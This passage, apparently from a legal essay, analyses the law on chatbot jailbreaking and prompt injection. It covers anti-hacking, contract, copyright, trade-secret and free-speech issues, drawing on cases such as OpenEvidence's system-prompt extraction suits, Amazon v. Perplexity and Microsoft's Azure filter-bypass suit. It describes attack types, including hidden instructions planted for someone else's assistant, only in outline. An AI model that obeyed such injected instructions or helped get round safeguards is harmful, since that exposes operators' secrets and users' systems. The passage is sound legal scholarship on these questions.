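In the first complaint, OpenEvidence (2025) accused Pathway Medical and its co-founder Louis Mullie of "dozens" of prompt injection attacks, which it described as cyberattacks in which hackers disguise malicious inputs as legitimate prompts. OpenEvidence alleged that they wanted to get its system prompt and build a copycat product. It made similar claims against Doximity, a network for doctors. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, an article on the legal news site legal.io, quotes OpenEvidence's lawyer Stephen Broome as saying that existing legal principles apply even though the facts might be new, because the CFAA already protects underlying computer code.

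Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) is the fullest answer any defendant has made to such a claim. Pathway said the case was about a single 15-minute chat. It argued that OpenEvidence's website was open to the public, that the complaint alleged only attempts to get the system prompt, and that blocking a competitor's accounts is not a loss the CFAA covers. In a footnote, it added that the chatbot had answered, in various wordings, that the question was outside its scope.

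The point about loss is strong, given what the Supreme Court said about technological harms. The point about failure helps in a civil case but would help less in a prosecution, because the CFAA also punishes attempts. The argument about public access is only partly convincing. Pathway relied on *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, where the Ninth Circuit reasoned in 2022 that the public parts of a website have no gates. That reasoning explains why Mullie could use the chatbot, but OpenEvidence had not made the system prompt public. The decision also would not have bound the court in Massachusetts, which is in a different circuit.

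OpenEvidence's strongest allegation may have been that Mullie entered an invalid identification number. The company asked American health professionals for this number before giving them unlimited access. Pathway replied that Mullie, a Canadian doctor, has no such number, and that anyone could have typed the same questions without an account. If a court had found that a false number gave him access to something closed to the public, it could have ruled for OpenEvidence on this element without deciding whether a prompt can be hacking.

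None of the three suits produced a final judgment. OpenEvidence dropped its case against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity had bought Pathway, and planned to pursue the allegations in its suit against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled its case against Veracity Health within days (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity then settled their own dispute, as Hughes reported on October 20, 2026 (*OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

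Decisions about other kinds of access are somewhat reassuring for jailbreakers. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, academics planned to test employment websites for discrimination by giving them false information, which would break the sites' terms. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded in 2020 that merely violating terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit had said much the same in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* in 2016.

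An AI company could, however, use *Power Ventures* against someone who comes back after a ban. The defendant's users had willingly shared their Facebook logins with it, but Facebook sent the defendant a letter telling it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that continued access after such a letter is unauthorised. Reid Southen replaced his Midjourney accounts after the company suspended them, and returning in that way may carry more risk under the CFAA than any prompt. A suspension notice isn't necessarily as clear as a lawyer's letter, and a court might treat an automatic one differently, but the company has at least told a particular person to stay out.

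The most important recent ruling concerns who accesses a computer when an AI agent acts for a user. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose AI agent can shop for customers, alleging that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. On March 9, 2026, a district judge found that Amazon would probably win and ordered Perplexity to stop (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on August 4, explaining that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity (as quoted in Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

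The ruling protects some AI developers, but it does little for jailbreakers, who are users themselves. It also doesn't decide whether getting past a chatbot's refusal would be unauthorised. Its effect is harder to predict when an attacker plants text containing hidden instructions for someone else's assistant. If the person who uses an assistant is the one who accesses a website, the attacker could argue that only the victim accessed anything. The victim's lawyer would answer that Perplexity's agent was doing what its user had asked, while an assistant that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions is not. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the holding as limited to the facts before the court, which leaves room for that answer.

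Microsoft's suit over its Azure OpenAI service involves real jailbreaks, but also an ordinary break-in. In a complaint filed in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of unnamed people of using stolen customer credentials to reach the service, building software that got around its content filters, and selling other people the means to make harmful images. Microsoft sued under the CFAA, among other laws, and in February 2025 it named four of the alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

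The stolen credentials make this an easy case under *Van Buren*. People who use someone else's key are entering a system without authorization, and Microsoft would have had a claim against them even if they had requested only harmless images. The case therefore isn't a precedent for suing customers who use their own accounts, though companies may well cite it as one.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Ballard Spahr describes this as part of a heightened enforcement landscape. The order is aimed at people who use AI as a tool against other computers. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot, gets it to write an exploit and uses that exploit on a hospital has committed a CFAA offence against the hospital, even if a court finds the jailbreak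 itself lawful. The order can't change what the CFAA means. The Justice Department has a policy against charging people for good-faith security research, but it doesn't stop a company from suing them.

### British and European law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader in some ways. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The person doesn't have to obtain anything, so Pathway's argument that its questions failed would not have been a defence. Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control access of that kind and doesn't have consent from someone who is, and the Act has no separate test of gates.

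This makes extracting a system prompt riskier in Britain. The user knows that the operator hides the text, and permission to chat is not obviously permission to read it. In 1999, the House of Lords held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. The case concerned an American Express employee who had permission to view the customer accounts assigned to her but opened others. The case against a user who only rewords a question is still weak, because the company has agreed to let the user run the model and the answer isn't data that the computer already held.

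Section 3 of the British Act could pose a greater legal risk. It covers unauthorised acts done with intent to impair the operation of a computer or program, or with recklessness about impairing it, even temporarily. A prosecutor might argue that a jailbreak briefly impairs the program meant to block harmful answers. The defence would say that the program ran exactly as built and produced a wrong result. The section's wording doesn't clearly favour either side. The section would much more easily cover someone who plants text that makes another person's assistant delete files.

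The European Union's Directive 2013/40 is closer to the American approach. Article 3 requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right to all or part of an information system when it is gained by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. A recital adds that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. A European jailbreaker would therefore argue about whether a refusal is a security measure, much like the American argument about gates. The directive sets only minimum rules, so a member state can adopt a broader offence, and the same conduct may lead to a charge in one country but not in another.

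## Claims under contract, copyright and trade secret law

Researchers who test other people's systems mention contract law far more often than anti-hacking laws, although anti-hacking laws carry heavier penalties. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on accounts from dozens of computer science researchers in the United States and Britain, and from lawyers and other professionals who have together helped thousands of researchers. Participants said that essential research often risks breaching the terms of service of the system under study. They named contract law most often, followed by the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud.

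The study is qualitative, and its ranking reflects what worried people rather than how often they were sued. It also covers computer science research in general rather than chatbots. But the same ranking would make sense for jailbreakers, because anyone can read in a chatbot's terms that the company forbids jailbreaking, whereas whether a jailbreak is unauthorised access depends on how a court reads *Van Buren*.

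Some participants had abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects. Others had found flaws and told nobody, which left them with collections that criminals would want. One of them reported turning down a stranger who offered "life-changing money" for such a collection and for their silence. Someone who keeps a universal jailbreak secret for fear of a lawsuit could face the same temptation.

Participants also said that a legal threat is costly and disruptive even when it is weak and the company never acts on it. One lawyer had often seen companies back down as soon as the researcher had a lawyer. This suggests that many of these threats are weak, though that is little help to researchers who can't afford a lawyer.

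### What the terms forbid

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), anyone who uses Claude enters a contract with the company, and the contract includes its usage policy. The current *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, and most of the changes clarify existing rules, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates from August. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces Google's clause.

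| Company | What users may not do | Exception | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" | Prior authorisation | Warning, limits on use, suspension or closure |
| OpenAI | "unsolicited safety testing"; "circumventing our safeguards" | Case-by-case approval for particular partners | Loss of access or other penalties |
| SpaceXSI | "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | Official red team or written consent | Suspension or closure |
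| Google | "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | Google's safety and bug testing programmes | Removal of content, suspension or closure |

OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing is the most awkward for researchers, because it covers testing even when no safeguard fails. OpenAI has asked the researchers it accepts into its biology bounty programme to test, but it hasn't asked a researcher who checks ChatGPT for racial bias on their own initiative, even if they use only ordinary questions. OpenAI doesn't list the ban among its November changes, so the ban probably predates them.

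Google's exception may be narrower than it looks, since Google's bug bounties exclude jailbreaks. A researcher who reports one through the feedback tools in a Google product would have to argue that those tools are a safety testing programme. Anthropic and SpaceXSI each give an address for reporting jailbreaks but forbid people to find them without permission. A researcher could reasonably argue that a company consents to the testing by asking for reports, but written consent would be safer.

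None of the four clauses distinguishes jailbreaking for a joke from jailbreaking to cause harm. Anthropic's comes closest, because it gives "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as an example, but its general wording also covers a user who bypasses a guardrail to get a harmless poem. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody and satire from its rule against impersonation but has no such exception for jailbreaking. It also forbids using Claude to bypass other services' guardrails, so a researcher who had Claude write jailbreaks for ChatGPT could break both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules.

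Under Anthropic's policy, running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so a person who innocently asks a question that Claude refuses has done nothing wrong. Any breach would come when the user knowingly tries to get past the refusal.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Henderson and Lemley doubt that most such terms would hold up in court. A licence is permission to use something that belongs to someone else, and they argue that AI companies probably have no copyright in their models' output and may have none in the weights. OpenAI comes close to conceding that it has no copyright in the output. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) assigns to the user all the company's rights "if any" in the output, so OpenAI would have trouble using copyright to take down a screenshot of an embarrassing reply.

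A company can still argue that the user agreed to its terms, whoever owns the text. Henderson and Lemley reply that federal copyright law may override that agreement. US contract law is mostly state law, and states can't create rights equivalent to copyright in material that Congress left free to copy. Courts disagree about how far this limit goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect them. In 2022, another appeals court rejected the lyrics website Genius's contract claim against Google for allegedly copying its transcriptions, because the claim was too close to a copyright claim.

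This argument is much stronger against some terms than others. A company that forbids users to train a rival model on its chatbot's answers is trying to control copying, and Henderson and Lemley think such terms that restrict competition are the least likely to survive. A ban on jailbreaking, by contrast, controls how people behave while using the company's servers. Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies really sell access to computing power. A business that sells access can normally set conditions on it, as a gym can forbid members to drop the weights.

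Their point that a contract binds only the people who made it is more useful to jailbreakers. Someone who reads a jailbroken answer on social media has promised the company nothing, so they can repeat it without breaching a contract. Anthropic says its policy applies even to the end users of other companies' products that contain Claude. But a customer who types into a shop's chatbot may never have heard of Anthropic, and American courts usually want evidence that people had fair notice of the terms and did something to accept them. Anthropic would have a better claim against the shop, which agreed to its terms.

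People who publish jailbreaks face more legal risk if they also have an account. SpaceXSI forbids "services that encourage others to violate these Terms", including websites that sell forbidden output. This fits Kriminal, the subscription service that ThreatDown found was running mainly on Grok. It might also fit a free site such as Alex Albert's Jailbreak Chat, though a company would look heavy-handed if it treated the two alike.

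Even if a court would enforce the terms, a company would need a reason to sue. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no developer had sued over its terms for damages or an injunction, although some had suspended accounts. xAI has since brought a contract suit. Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers had held back because their legal case is weak. They don't think cost was the reason, because these companies can afford lawyers.

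A simpler explanation is that a company has little to gain by suing an ordinary jailbreaker. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and a subscriber who gets a chatbot to write a rude poem has used only a little computing time, which the subscription already covers. The company might claim the cost of repairing the filter, but the user would answer that the company was improving its own product. Suing a business that resells jailbroken access makes more sense, because the company can point to lost sales and the seller may be able to pay damages.

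OpenAI's own terms would also slow down a claim for money against an individual. OpenAI generally has to attempt an informal settlement and then go to a private arbitrator, unless the user opted out of arbitration in time. It can go directly to court only for a small claim or for an order to stop abuse of its services or infringement of its intellectual property. Organisations face more risk because they agree to cover OpenAI's costs if someone else sues over how they used the service. Individuals do not agree to this, but a university that signs up for its laboratory might.

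A jailbreaker also can't safely rely on a company's past tolerance. OpenAI welcomed public red-teaming in 2023, but under its current terms, failing to enforce a rule doesn't waive its right to enforce it later.

### Closing the account

A company rarely needs to go to court, because it can close the account without proving a loss or persuading a judge that its terms are valid. It is then up to the user to complain. Anthropic may act if it suspects a violation. OpenAI may act if it decides that a user broke the rules or, even without a breach, that the person's use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone.

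Even attempts to get around safety protections can count as misuse, which Google looks for with automated systems and human reviewers, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Google can also impose a far heavier penalty than most of its rivals. According to ConductAtlas, a violation may lead to the loss of a user's Google Account, which for many people also holds years of email and photographs. Someone testing Gemini would be wise not to use their main account, though Google's terms also forbid fake accounts.

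Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals in those months, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. The appeals process is an improvement on early 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found none at Anthropic.

These figures don't show how many people lost an account for jailbreaking, because Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason. The total also includes people who broke its rules on where Claude is available, and probably many accounts that spammers opened in bulk and had no reason to appeal for. The successful appeals show that Anthropic bans tens of thousands of people by mistake. A mistaken ban could ruin a researcher's series of tests even if the company later reverses it.

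Regaining access after a ban is a separate breach. Anthropic forbids banned users to open a new account or use an existing one, and forbids anyone else to give them access, so a colleague who lends a banned researcher a login risks losing the account. A user who thinks a ban was wrong can appeal but has little prospect of compensation. OpenAI, for example, limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous year, whichever is more, where the law allows this.

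Anthropic can also apply a milder sanction by letting Claude end the conversation. It plans to use this as the main way to enforce the most discussed addition to its policy, a rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the rule's wording doesn't mention banning users. Bans are still possible, though, because the policy's general penalties apply to every rule.

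The new rule should rarely affect jailbreakers. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as saying the rule will apply only to extreme cases "with no discernible purpose", not to ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or model testing. Unlike most of these rules, it depends on the user's purpose. A tester who insults Claude for hours to see whether its refusals weaken therefore wouldn't break this rule, but may still break the one against jailbreaking.

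### Section 1201 and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, for example by decrypting an encrypted film or disabling the lock on software. It applies even if the person then copies nothing. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act without proof of loss, and wilful circumvention for profit is a crime. The section also forbids supplying tools designed for circumvention.

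Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention. In 2010 the Librarian exempted people who jailbreak their phones to run other software. They needed the exemption because a phone jailbreak removes a lock on the phone's copyrighted software. A researcher would need a similar exemption to jailbreak a chatbot if that were the same kind of act.

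In the review that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for trustworthiness, including for bias and other harmful output. Academics, the Hacking Policy Council and others supported them, and the Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the Copyright Office about the need for protection. The Librarian of Congress acknowledged the value of the research but refused the exemption.

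The Copyright Office refused the exemption for a reason that favored the researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose Hacking Policy Council took part in the review, the Office didn't think the usual methods alone violated section 1201, so there was nothing to exempt. The Office listed jailbreak prompts and prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests.

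The Office's reading fits how a chatbot works. A user who rewords a refused question has already passed the login that controls access to the company's software, and never gets a copy of that software, which stays on the company's servers. The reply is new text rather than a copyrighted work that the company had locked away. The reading should also protect people who publish prompts, because a prompt that doesn't circumvent anything is unlikely to count as an illegal circumvention tool.

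But an exemption would have been safer, because a judge doesn't have to follow the Office's reading, although a defendant would certainly quote it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that other methods, such as breaking encryption to study a model, could still violate section 1201. The existing exemption for good-faith security research might not help someone who bypasses a digital lock to look for discrimination, because discrimination isn't necessarily a security problem. Participants in Pisaniello and colleagues' study said that even the security exemption doesn't always remove the worry.

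The Office's answer also doesn't affect other laws. If Anthropic bans a researcher who then opens a second account, the researcher probably hasn't violated section 1201 but has clearly broken Anthropic's policy and may face a claim under the CFAA.

The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. In the last review, petitions for new exemptions were due in August 2023, more than a year before the decision. If the Copyright Office follows a similar timetable, the deadline to petition for an AI exemption in 2027 would be about August 2026.

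### When a system prompt is a trade secret

A company that can't use section 1201 against someone who extracts its system prompt might try trade secret law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. To win, the owner must also show misappropriation, which usually means someone acquired the secret by improper means, or used or disclosed it without permission.

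Some system prompts could qualify as trade secrets. A medical company might spend months working out which instructions make a model cite good studies and express uncertainty, and a rival that got the text could skip that work. A shop's instruction to be polite and talk only about its own goods has no value to a competitor, even if the shop keeps it secret.

Secrecy is harder to show. The company puts the system prompt into every conversation and relies on the model not to repeat it. That may have seemed reasonable before Kevin Liu got Bing Chat to reveal its instructions, but developers have since had years of warning that these prompts leak. The law doesn't demand perfect security, so a company that also filters replies and forbids extraction in its terms would have a fair argument that it took reasonable steps to keep the prompt secret. Anthropic can't make that argument about the system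 prompts it publishes in its developer documentation.

The biggest uncertainty is whether asking a chatbot for its instructions is improper. The Act lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means, but treats reverse engineering as lawful. A user who works out a prompt from the chatbot's ordinary answers is reverse engineering it. A user who pretends to be one of the company's engineers is closer to misrepresentation, although they have deceived a program rather than a person.

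*Compulife Software v. Newman*, a 2020 appeals court decision, gives companies some support. The defendants used a bot to collect a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that taking so many quotes by bot might be improper even though anyone could look up a single one. A company could argue by analogy that permission to chat doesn't include permission to run thousands of automated attempts to extract its prompt. The analogy is much weaker for someone who asks a few questions by hand.

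OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway Medical could have tested these questions, because OpenEvidence also claimed that its system prompt was a trade secret. The invalid identification number that Louis Mullie allegedly entered would have mattered here as well, since misrepresentation is an improper means. But the number allegedly got him more access to the chatbot, not the prompt. Pathway's objection that the complaint described only attempts is serious here too, because the Act lets owners sue over misappropriation, not failed attempts at it.

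OpenEvidence dropped the case before the court ruled on any of this, and its related suits ended in settlements, so a company that wants to protect a prompt has no decision from these suits to rely on. The company also has to act quickly, because once the prompt has spread across the internet, a court can punish the person who leaked it but can't make it secret again.

### OpenAI's claim that The New York Times hacked ChatGPT

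In its lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times filed examples of ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles almost word for word. OpenAI responded in a February 2024 motion that the newspaper had paid someone to hack the company's products, and that it had taken tens of thousands of attempts to get these results. The newspaper's lawyer, Ian Crosby, answered that what OpenAI called hacking was simply using the company's products to look for evidence of copying.

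OpenAI had a fair point about the evidence. If a tester needs thousands of tries and a carefully built prompt to get an article out of ChatGPT, ordinary readers are unlikely to be using it to read articles for free, which affects how much harm the copying does. But OpenAI could have made this argument about frequency without accusing anyone of hacking. The number of attempts is also weak evidence of whether the model had stored the articles, since a prompt can hardly extract text that isn't there in some form.

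Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some of the secondary claims in April 2025 and let the main copyright claims go ahead. He did not rule on whether the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT, and he didn't need to decide how its testers had obtained the examples, because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. He also let the newspaper pursue a claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users, which could survive only if it was plausible that other people were getting infringing text too.

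OpenAI made no claim for breach of its terms, so the court didn't decide whether they are enforceable. But accusing the newspaper of hacking was not enough to keep the results of its prompts out of the case at the start. This matters to anyone who needs a chatbot's output to prove a complaint against its maker, whose terms may forbid the prompts needed to get that output.

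## Whether an expressive purpose is a legal defence

A user who loses a Claude account over a satirical jailbreak can't use the First Amendment to get it back. The amendment stops the government from abridging free speech, and Anthropic is a private company. The amendment would apply if a city ran a chatbot for residents and banned someone for making it mock the mayor.

When a company sues, it asks a court to apply the law, and the First Amendment can limit what that law may punish. The leading case on DVD-decryption code was a private suit by film studios, and the judges still had to decide whether the Constitution allowed the order the studios wanted. The First Amendment is a weaker defence against contract claims. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it. The law on keeping promises applied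 to everyone, and the newspapers had taken on the duty themselves. An AI company could make the same argument against a user who agreed not to jailbreak its chatbot.

### A prompt as ordinary language

An expressive purpose is therefore most useful against a statute, and Albert and colleagues explain how a jailbreaker might use it against the CFAA. They start from *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A sentence in English should have at least as strong a claim to be speech. Albert and colleagues think it shouldn't make much legal difference whether a jailbreak is written in code or English, but they expect judges to be more sympathetic to plain English.

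Albert and colleagues consider how the First Amendment might limit the CFAA's provision on transmissions that damage a computer. A defendant would argue that punishing an English sentence under this provision is unconstitutional, and that the court should read the provision narrowly to avoid the conflict. The court would probably apply at least intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Albert and colleagues doubt that a CFAA claim based on a simple request to ignore earlier instructions would survive that test.

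The closest case is *MBTA v. Anderson*. In 2008 Boston's transit authority sued three MIT students who were about to give a talk at DEFCON, a hackers' convention, on how to ride the subway for free. It argued that the talk itself would be a damaging transmission. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied for the students that this reading of the law would conflict with the First Amendment. One judge blocked the talk with a temporary order, and the students never gave it. A second judge later thought that speaking to an audience was probably not what Congress meant by a transmission, but the case settled without an opinion.

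*Sandvig*, the case about testing employment websites for discrimination, followed a similar course. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia at first let the researchers' free speech claim proceed and dismissed their other claims. It then decided that breaking a site's terms was not a crime under the CFAA, so it never had to rule on whether punishing the researchers would be unconstitutional. In both cases the First Amendment helped, if at all, by giving the judge a reason to read the CFAA narrowly. Albert and colleagues admit that direct challenges to the CFAA haven't been particularly successful.

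Albert and colleagues also raise the best objection to their argument, which is that a prompt makes a computer do something. If a prompt deletes other customers' files, a prosecutor can say that the charge is for the deletion, whatever words caused it. That makes the law look better tailored than they allow. Their argument is stronger for a prompt that has no such effect, but then there is probably no damage to charge.

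It is also unclear whose speech a chatbot's reply is. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), a law review article, argues that an AI's answer is no more the asker's speech than a human's answer would be. It accepts that laws restricting the tools people use to speak face some First Amendment review, though less strict. Courts have only begun to consider this question. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, but reports that a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI on First Amendment grounds. The case later settled.

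This uncertainty doesn't affect someone who publishes a conversation with a chatbot. When Ashley Beauchamp posted the poem by DPD's chatbot on X, he was speaking to the public about a company, and he was free to use machine-written text to make his point. A jailbreaker usually has a much stronger free-speech claim for publishing the exchange than for typing the prompt.

### The munitions shirts and Bernstein

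Programmers fought over a similar mixture of words and function in the 1990s, when the United States government regulated encryption software as a weapon. *Roadside T Shirt*, a column from about 1996, notes that the software appeared on the munitions list between laser targeting systems and particle beam weapons. Exporting it without a licence was illegal, and "export" included showing technical data to a foreigner inside the country. The State Department allowed Phil Karn to export a printed book on cryptography but not a disk containing the book's source code.

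Campaigners responded with a T-shirt printed with code for RSA, a published encryption method. They added a machine-readable barcode of the code so that the shirt would qualify as a munition. They called the shirt a "classic example of civil disobedience" and promised a refund to any customer who was arrested. Americans and Canadians could order it from an American address, and everyone else had to order it from England.

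Route Fifty's *The latest weapon in encryption war* (1996) accepted that the shirt was in effect a munition, but this seems to have been only its makers' reading of the rules. Raph Levien sent shirts to the State Department and asked for a ruling, but the envelope came back unopened, according to *Re: CJR returned to sender* (1995), a message on the Cypherpunks mailing list. The shirt satirised an export rule well, but it never led to a legal test of whether wearing one was a crime.

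As a graduate student, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued and won, first in the district court and then, in May 1999, before a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit. Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that it was regulating only what the code could do. Fletcher rejected the view that "even one drop" of functionality removes code's protection as speech, and pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands.

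That remark fits chatbots well, but a jailbreaker can't rely on it as precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a new appeals ruling. Fletcher's opinion was also narrower than people often remember. She objected to a system that gave officials almost unlimited discretion to stop a scientist from publishing, but she didn't decide whether the government could punish someone for what a command does to a computer.

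Bernstein had described Snuffle in a mathematical paper, in source code and in English instructions for programming a computer to run it. According to a footnote in the Ninth Circuit opinion, the State Department eventually exempted the paper but not the code or the English instructions. Officials evidently thought that instructions in ordinary language could be as functional as code, so writing in plain English may not be enough to establish an expressive defence.

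### Corley and purely functional code

Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, on the magazine's website. Film studios sued under the part of the DMCA that forbids supplying circumvention tools. When a judge ordered Corley to take the program down, he linked to copies elsewhere and called this electronic civil disobedience. The studios won their case in 2001.

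In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order barring Corley from posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, or linking to sites that offered it. The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key, reasoning that a government that bans skeleton keys because they open jail cells may also ban one with a slogan on it, since the ban isn't aimed at the slogan. It also rejected Corley's argument that the studios had to show an intent to cause harm before a judge could forbid the links.

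Corley's lawyers compared code to a recipe. The Second Circuit replied that a recipe does nothing until a cook understands it and decides to act, whereas a program can take effect worldwide at the click of a mouse. A jailbreak prompt falls somewhere between the two, because most prompts can be understood by reading them, but a user can paste one into a chat box with little more thought than a mouse click takes. The court also said that a programmer's communication with the computer itself is never protected, which weakens the defence for a user whose only audience is the chatbot.

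*Corley* poses a limited threat to people who publish jailbreaks because the studios relied on a statute aimed at circumvention tools, and the Copyright Office doesn't think jailbreak prompts violate that statute. But if Congress passed a similar law against jailbreaks, *Corley* would be a strong precedent for upholding it.

A newer decision makes it harder to prove that code is expressive. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains that in 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give digital files for 3D-printing firearms to people without a gun manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, challenged the law, and in February 2026 a Third Circuit panel ruled against it in an opinion by Judge Cheryl Ann Krause. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the panel accepted that code can be protected speech but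 found that the company hadn't offered enough facts to show that its own code was expressive. A line quoted in Mr. Colion Noir's *Third Circuit*, an article on a gun-rights site, denies protection to "purely functional code" with no actual or intended expressive use.

In April the Third Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling upholding New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026). In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expression. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a jailbreak written as a short story would have a reasonable claim to protection, but a string of symbols that only confuses the model would have very little claim unless it appeared in a paper explaining why the model fails.

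### "This shirt is a munition"

After the government suspended foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, Katie Moussouris imagined a new version of the 1990s joke shirt in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The front would read "fix this code", the request that Fable 5 had accepted, and the back would declare the shirt a munition.

Her shirt would have been perfectly legal, unlike the 1990s original, which carried the software that the government restricted. The 2026 order restricted access to two models, and nobody had banned the three common programming words on her shirt. A constitutional challenge to the order would have had to concern the models, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether even a model's weights are speech. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026,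 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

But Moussouris was making a policy argument, and the joke serves that purpose better than it did in the 1990s. The government had reason to worry about what RSA code did, whereas her point was that the supposed bypass was an ordinary request from a defender.

### Published instructions for crime

American courts don't treat all instructions for crime alike, which matters for anyone who posts a prompt that gets dangerous answers from a chatbot. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can't punish someone for advocating lawbreaking unless the speech is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Few jailbreak posts would meet that test, because a stranger who reads one may use it next month or never.

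*Brandenburg* protects advocacy, but explaining how to commit a crime may not count as advocacy. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued Paladin, the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment didn't bar the families' claim that Paladin had aided and abetted the murders. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals and knew they would use the book. It settled before trial. Few publishers would concede this, so *Rice* supports suing publishers who mean to help criminals much more strongly than it supports suing everyone whose readers do harm.

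Other rulings show that First Amendment protection depends heavily on the facts. The Second Circuit cited decisions that denied protection to instructions for building explosives and evading tax, but also one that protected a magazine's description of a dangerous sex act. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia that called a poisonous mushroom safe. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher in 1991, reasoning that the ideas in a book aren't a product that can be defective, but suggested that software that doesn't work as designed might be such a product.

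Congress has also made it a crime to distribute information on making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent to help a federal crime of violence, or to give it to someone known to be planning one. A jailbreaker who posts a chatbot's full bomb instructions to embarrass its developer probably lacks that intent. But sending them to a man who has said he wants to bomb a courthouse would probably be a crime, even though a chatbot wrote them.

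A general-purpose jailbreak is less directly connected to any crime than *Hit Man* was. The prompt contains no instructions for murder, and its author usually has no idea what readers will ask for. That makes it hard to show that the author meant to assist a particular crime. Intent is much easier to infer when sellers advertise a jailbroken chatbot to criminals, as Kriminal's did.

### What parody protects

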